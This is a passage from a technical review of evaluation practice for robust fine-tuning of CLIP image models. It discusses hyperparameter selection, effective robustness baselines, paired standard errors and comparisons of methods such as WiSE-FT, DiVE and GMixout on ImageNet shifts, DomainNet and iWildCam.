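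A rival method's reported accuracy can vary even more between papers. CaRot fine-tunes both encoders while training the model to agree with a moving average of itself. Morelli and colleagues copied its results from an earlier paper, and the four OOD accuracies they list average 63.4%. Yuan and colleagues ran CaRot themselves and got an average of 58.4%, although ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. FRR-FT is 4.6 points ahead of the CaRot average from Yuan and colleagues' run and 0.4 points behind the one from the copied results.

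The safest way to compare a new method with an existing one is to rerun the existing method, report its published score next to the rerun score, and explain any large gap. The published score is the best known for that method but was measured under different conditions, while a rerun under the same conditions as the new method may be badly tuned.

(Both papers print a CaRot average that disagrees with their own per-shift figures, 63.7 instead of 63.4 and 58.9 instead of 58.4. Nobody could notice this if they had published only the averages.)

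### Choosing settings without the shifted labels

Researchers should not tune on the shifted test sets, because someone deploying a model rarely has labels for the shift it will meet. Choosing hyperparameters by ID accuracy avoids that mistake, but ID accuracy is an unreliable guide to robustness. Wortsman and colleagues tried two learning rates whose accuracies differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under shift. On 10,000 held-out images, an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 0.35 points. A researcher choosing by ID accuracy could therefore easily end up with either learning rate, and the reported OOD accuracy would depend largely on luck.

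According to Wortsman and colleagues, one advantage of WiSE-FT is that it makes the choice of settings less critical. A comparison can show this by reporting the spread of OOD accuracy across all settings whose ID accuracy is close to the best, instead of only the chosen run.

Choosing the mixing coefficient α raises the same difficulty. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, found that ensembles of a zero-shot and a fine-tuned model reach their highest ID and highest OOD accuracy at different values of α. Picking α by ID accuracy therefore gives up some OOD accuracy. Fixing it at the default of 0.5 avoids selection but works badly on some tasks. The two rules can favour different methods, so researchers should state which one they used and apply it to every method.

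SAE-FT's reported lead over WiSE-FT under distribution shift depends on the strength of its penalty. As Morelli and colleagues raised the strength from 50 to 90, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%, while average accuracy on the four shifts rose from 64.0% to 64.7%. Choosing the strength by ImageNet accuracy would have given 50, where SAE-FT is 0.4 points below WiSE-FT's shift average of 64.4%. At the strength they used, 70, it is 0.2 points above. They chose the penalty's settings by a search but do not state which data guided it. SAE-FT has higher ImageNet accuracy than WiSE-FT at every strength, so it may well still be the better method.

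Another problem with ImageNet is that researchers use its public validation images as the ID test set. Suzuki and colleagues tuned the strength of DiVE's penalty on those images and then reported accuracy on them. Because they compared only five values on 50,000 images, this probably inflated DiVE's ID accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Tuning on a held-out part of the training set would have avoided the problem with little extra work.

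A more serious concern is unequal tuning. The DiVE paper tried five penalty strengths for DiVE but used a fixed strength from earlier work for two of its rivals, though it tuned the learning rate for all of them. One of those rivals, SnD, keeps the image vectors where they were before fine-tuning. The paper reports that a stronger penalty would have badly lowered SnD's ID accuracy, which is evidence that the fixed strength was not the reason SnD lost.

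Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts does little to predict robustness to natural ones. Artificially altered ID images are therefore a poor substitute for shifted data when choosing settings, even though they come with labels. Another option is to tune on one natural shift and report only the others, provided that every method gets the same treatment.

### Comparing at equal ID accuracy

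Suzuki and colleagues provide a nearly ideal matched comparison. They averaged the weights of FLYP with those of the pretrained model, choosing α by ID accuracy, and set the result beside DiVE without averaging:

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts | Mean of ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP with weight averaging | 82.5 | 62.3 | 57.3 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| DiVE with weight averaging | 82.6 | 63.5 | 64.6 |

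The first two models have the same ID accuracy, so any single-ID baseline predicts the same OOD accuracy for both, and DiVE's lead in ρ equals its 0.9-point lead in OOD accuracy. Because of rounding, the two ID accuracies could differ by up to 0.1 points, but this would change the lead by only about 0.1 points if the baseline has a slope of 1.

Two models with equal accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes may still differ in accuracy on the subsets of classes that ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet use, and then their baselines no longer cancel. This matters most for ImageNet-A because its baseline is so steep. If DiVE were half a point more accurate on the ImageNet images of ImageNet-A's 200 classes, a slope of 8 would raise its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-A by 4 points. That would raise its average predicted accuracy over the five shifts by 0.8 points and remove nearly all of its lead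 in ρ. Researchers should therefore report ID accuracy on each subset as well as on the full test set.

The second complication is that the multi-ID baseline cancels out only if the models also match on web images, which they probably don't here. The last column of the table gives zero-shot accuracy on ten datasets that neither method used for fine-tuning, covering subjects such as flowers, cars and textures. DiVE's 6.4-point lead there suggests that it forgot less of its pretraining, and it also saw CC3M's web images during fine-tuning. It is therefore likely to be more accurate on a web test set, which would raise its predicted OOD accuracy. If each point of web accuracy raised the prediction by 0.6 points, a 1.5-point advantage on web images would erase DiVE's lead in effective robustness.

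DiVE's result also depends on which extra data it uses. With COCO Captions, a set of 118,000 captioned images, in place of CC3M, its average OOD accuracy is 62.3%, the same as FLYP with weight averaging. DiVE also takes about 64% longer per epoch than FLYP and uses 2.7 times as much memory. It does have a 0.9-point lead on these test sets, but some users would not accept the extra training time and memory for that gain.

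### Comparing whole curves

Most pairs of methods don't have the same ID accuracy, so it helps to compare their curves. The researcher varies a setting that trades ID against OOD accuracy, such as α or the strength of a penalty, and plots one curve per method. To compare the methods at a particular ID accuracy, the researcher interpolates between the two nearest points on each curve. If one curve is higher wherever the two overlap, that method is better at every ID accuracy in that range. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the ID accuracy the user needs.

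The α curve is especially useful because weight averaging works with almost any fine-tuning method, as results for GMixout show. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the photographs in DomainNet and tested it on the dataset's clip art, sketches and paintings of the same classes. GMixout's mean accuracy on those three styles was 68.3%, compared with 60.2% for standard fine-tuning. But averaging the weights of the standard fine-tuned model with those of the zero-shot model, at α = 0.5, raised its OOD accuracy to 68.9%, slightly above GMixout's.

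Averaging helps GMixout too, but it changes the ranking:

| Method, averaged with the zero-shot model | Accuracy on photographs (ID) | Mean accuracy on other styles (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 92.0 | 68.9 |
| Model Soups | 92.2 | 69.9 |
| GMixout | 90.1 | 69.9 |

With averaging, GMixout and Model Soups have the same OOD accuracy, but Model Soups is 2.1 points better on photographs. GMixout would have the higher ρ under any rising baseline, purely because its ID accuracy is lower, yet few users would prefer it on these figures. GMixout also takes much less compute to train, which is a separate reason to choose it. Without averaging, Model Soups was 4 points behind GMixout under shift. Most of that gap reflected how far each method had moved from the zero-shot model, and α can adjust that distance after training.

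*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity* plots full curves over α for CLIP with and without the ED penalty, and finds a better trade-off with the penalty. Both curves start from the same zero-shot model, so they meet at α = 0. Methods should be compared along such curves at equal ID accuracy, because the same α can put two methods at different points in the trade-off.

### How large a difference is meaningful

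A difference between two methods can come from the test images or from the training runs. The first source is easy to overestimate, because both models classify the same images and their errors overlap. Suppose that, out of n images, b are right only under method A and c only under method B. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that, of 10,000 test images, only method A classifies 550 correctly and only method B classifies another 450 correctly. Method A then leads by 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.32 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 0.6 points for accuracies near 74%, and the lead would look much less certain. Publishing each model's predictions for every image would let anyone calculate the smaller, paired standard error.

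Comparing two methods requires several seeds because results vary between training runs. This variation is often small on ImageNet, where Suzuki and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points in average OOD accuracy over three seeds. On smaller or less balanced datasets, it can be larger than the claimed improvement. For example, Morelli and colleagues report an OOD score of 38.1 for SAE-FT on iWildCam, against 37.1 for the best rival, but SAE-FT's standard deviation over three runs is 1.6, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

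Three seeds give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. Running more than one seed also doesn't test whether the learning rate was badly chosen, because every seed uses the same one.

### What the five papers report

All five papers report ID accuracy and average OOD accuracy on ImageNet and its shifts, and somewhere give results for each shift separately. Only two give standard deviations for both their own method and a reference run on ImageNet. None of the five reports ρ in its main results. Morelli and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues, but only for the claim that CLIP is more robust than models trained on the individual datasets. Shi and colleagues dispute that claim using their two-ID evaluation.

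For ImageNetV2, the published accuracies are enough to compute the missing score with the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted:

| Model (CLIP ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | +6.5 |
| L2SP, as run by Yuan and colleagues | 75.5 | 68.4 | +4.9 |
| WiSE-FT, as listed by Morelli and colleagues | 81.7 | 72.8 | +1.9 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 73.8 | +1.9 |
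| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | +1.5 |
| GMixout | 82.8 | 73.6 | +1.3 |
| FRR-FT | 83.3 | 73.7 | +0.8 |
| ED | 82.2 | 72.0 | +0.5 |

All five new methods keep less than a third of the zero-shot model's ρ on this shift. The differences among them are too small to rank them, since standard ImageNet models deviate from the trend line by up to a percentage point.

L2SP, which penalises moving the weights away from their pretrained values, has the highest ρ of the fine-tuned models but is 6 to 8 points less accurate on ImageNet than the others. The penalty was probably too strong in this run, and a weaker one would have made the comparison fairer. Yuan and colleagues note that L2SP traded ID accuracy for OOD accuracy.

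The score is most informative for ED. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity* describes its gains on all five shifts as greater robustness. On ImageNetV2, accuracy rose by 1.15 points over standard fine-tuning, but ImageNet accuracy also rose by 0.84 points, so ρ went up by only 0.1. An ordinary improvement of that size on ImageNet would bring nearly all of the ImageNetV2 gain. Over all five shifts, OOD accuracy rose by 1.6 points, so average ρ improved only if the combined baseline has a slope below about 1.9. The penalty made the model more accurate on every test set, but it is uncertain whether it made the model more robust as measured by ρ.

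A useful results table would give each method's ID accuracy, its OOD accuracy on every shift, and its ρ on every shift with a reliable baseline, all with standard deviations over seeds. A note below the table should describe the baseline: which models were fitted and how many, the range of their ID accuracies, the scale, the slope and intercept, and the classes used. A reader who prefers another baseline can then recalculate ρ without rerunning any model.

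### Why ImageNet is not enough

ImageNet is a favourable case for methods that stay close to the zero-shot model, because CLIP already classifies its images well. iWildCam is much harder for CLIP: Aminbeidokhti and colleagues report F1 scores of 11.5 ID and 12.7 OOD for the zero-shot ViT-B/16. Standard fine-tuning raises these to 46.5 and 36.4, but applying WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 lowers them to 38.6 and 31.1. (One table's caption says macro F1 and the other's says micro F1, but the zero-shot scores are identical, so both tables probably use the same measure.) They conclude that WiSE-FT has no benefit on this task, although it improved every standard method they tried on DomainNet.

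Morelli and colleagues got almost the same scores at α = 0.5. Even at their best α (0.8), WiSE-FT scored 44.8 ID and 33.1 OOD, compared with 47.2 and 35.6 for standard fine-tuning. Since α = 1 is standard fine-tuning, the best α should never do worse. Either the search left out α = 1 or the two rows come from different fine-tuning runs.

Averaging can help even when the zero-shot model is weak. Wortsman and colleagues found that, with the larger ViT-L/14@336px, α = 0.5 improved OOD performance on iWildCam by 6.2 points and lowered ID performance by at most 0.3 points. On the FMoW satellite images, where zero-shot CLIP is also poor, Morelli and colleagues found that α = 0.5 lowered ID accuracy by 7.1 points and left OOD accuracy unchanged, while α = 0.9 slightly improved both. The benefit of averaging depends on the combination of task, model and α, so a ranking from ImageNet may not hold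 on other tasks.

The rankings of other methods also vary by dataset. In experiments by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, PACE, which trains a small number of added weights, came second to GMixout on DomainNet, with an average OOD accuracy of 71.5%. On iWildCam, its OOD score was 32.3, below that of standard fine-tuning.

ρ could hide WiSE-FT's failure on iWildCam. In the runs of Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, averaging lowered the ID score by 7.9 points and the OOD score by 5.3. If the baseline falls by more than 5.3 points over that range, which happens with any slope above 0.67, WiSE-FT gets the higher ρ despite being worse on both test sets. The negative τ exposes the problem immediately.

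The reported gain also depends on the reference run. Four of the new methods reach similar OOD scores on iWildCam, from 37.2 for DiVE to 39.3 for FRR-FT. Three of the papers report gains of 2.0 to 2.5 points over standard fine-tuning, while Yuan and colleagues report 17.0, mostly because their standard fine-tuned model scored only 22.3, compared with 35.0 to 36.4 in the other three papers.

### Measures that answer other questions

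Raw OOD accuracy is the better guide for someone choosing between finished models. Such a user wants few errors, and it makes no difference whether a model avoids them through robustness or through being a better classifier in general. If a share q of future images will be shifted, a model's expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · acc_ID + q · acc_OOD

On ImageNet, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues report accuracies of 82.8% ID and 60.7% OOD for GMixout, and 84.4% ID and 60.0% OOD for Model Soups. GMixout has higher expected accuracy only if q, the share of inputs that are OOD, is above about 0.7. This calculation doesn't use a baseline, but the test sets must resemble the shift the user expects.

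The main score of the ImageNet-RIB benchmark, average τ relative to the pretrained model, measures how much of the model's existing ability fine-tuning destroys. It is better suited to this than ρ because it uses the pretrained model as the reference and doesn't depend on a single fine-tuning dataset. But a method that changes nothing scores zero, which is higher than the scores of many methods that learn something useful, so the score should be reported with accuracy on the fine-tuning data.

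For questions about many models at once, researchers can use partial correlations, as *CNS-Bench* (2025) and *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) do. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together after removing what a third predicts about each. If y and z are accuracies on two shifted test sets and x is ID accuracy, it is

r(y, z | x) = (r_yz − r_xy · r_xz) / √((1 − r_xy²)(1 − r_xz²))

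where r_yz is the ordinary correlation between y and z, and likewise for the others. Suppose that r_yz is 0.90, r_xy is 0.95 and r_xz is 0.90. The partial correlation is then only 0.33, so most of the apparent agreement between the two shifts came from ID accuracy.

Removing the linear effect of ID accuracy from OOD accuracy leaves each model's distance from a fitted line, which is its effective robustness, ρ, on whatever scale the line uses. The partial correlation between two shifts therefore indicates whether models with high ρ on one shift also tend to have high ρ on the other. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* tested this on language models during fine-tuning and found no general pattern, since the correlation between two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another.

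The partial correlation is a better guide than any single ρ to whether a robustness result is likely to extend to a new shift. It can't replace ρ for comparing two methods, because it needs many models and doesn't give a difference in percentage points. It is also unstable when ID accuracy explains nearly all the variation in OOD accuracy. On ImageNetV2, standard models lie almost exactly on the line, so their small distances from it are partly sampling noise, and a partial correlation near zero may mean only that there was little variation left to measure.
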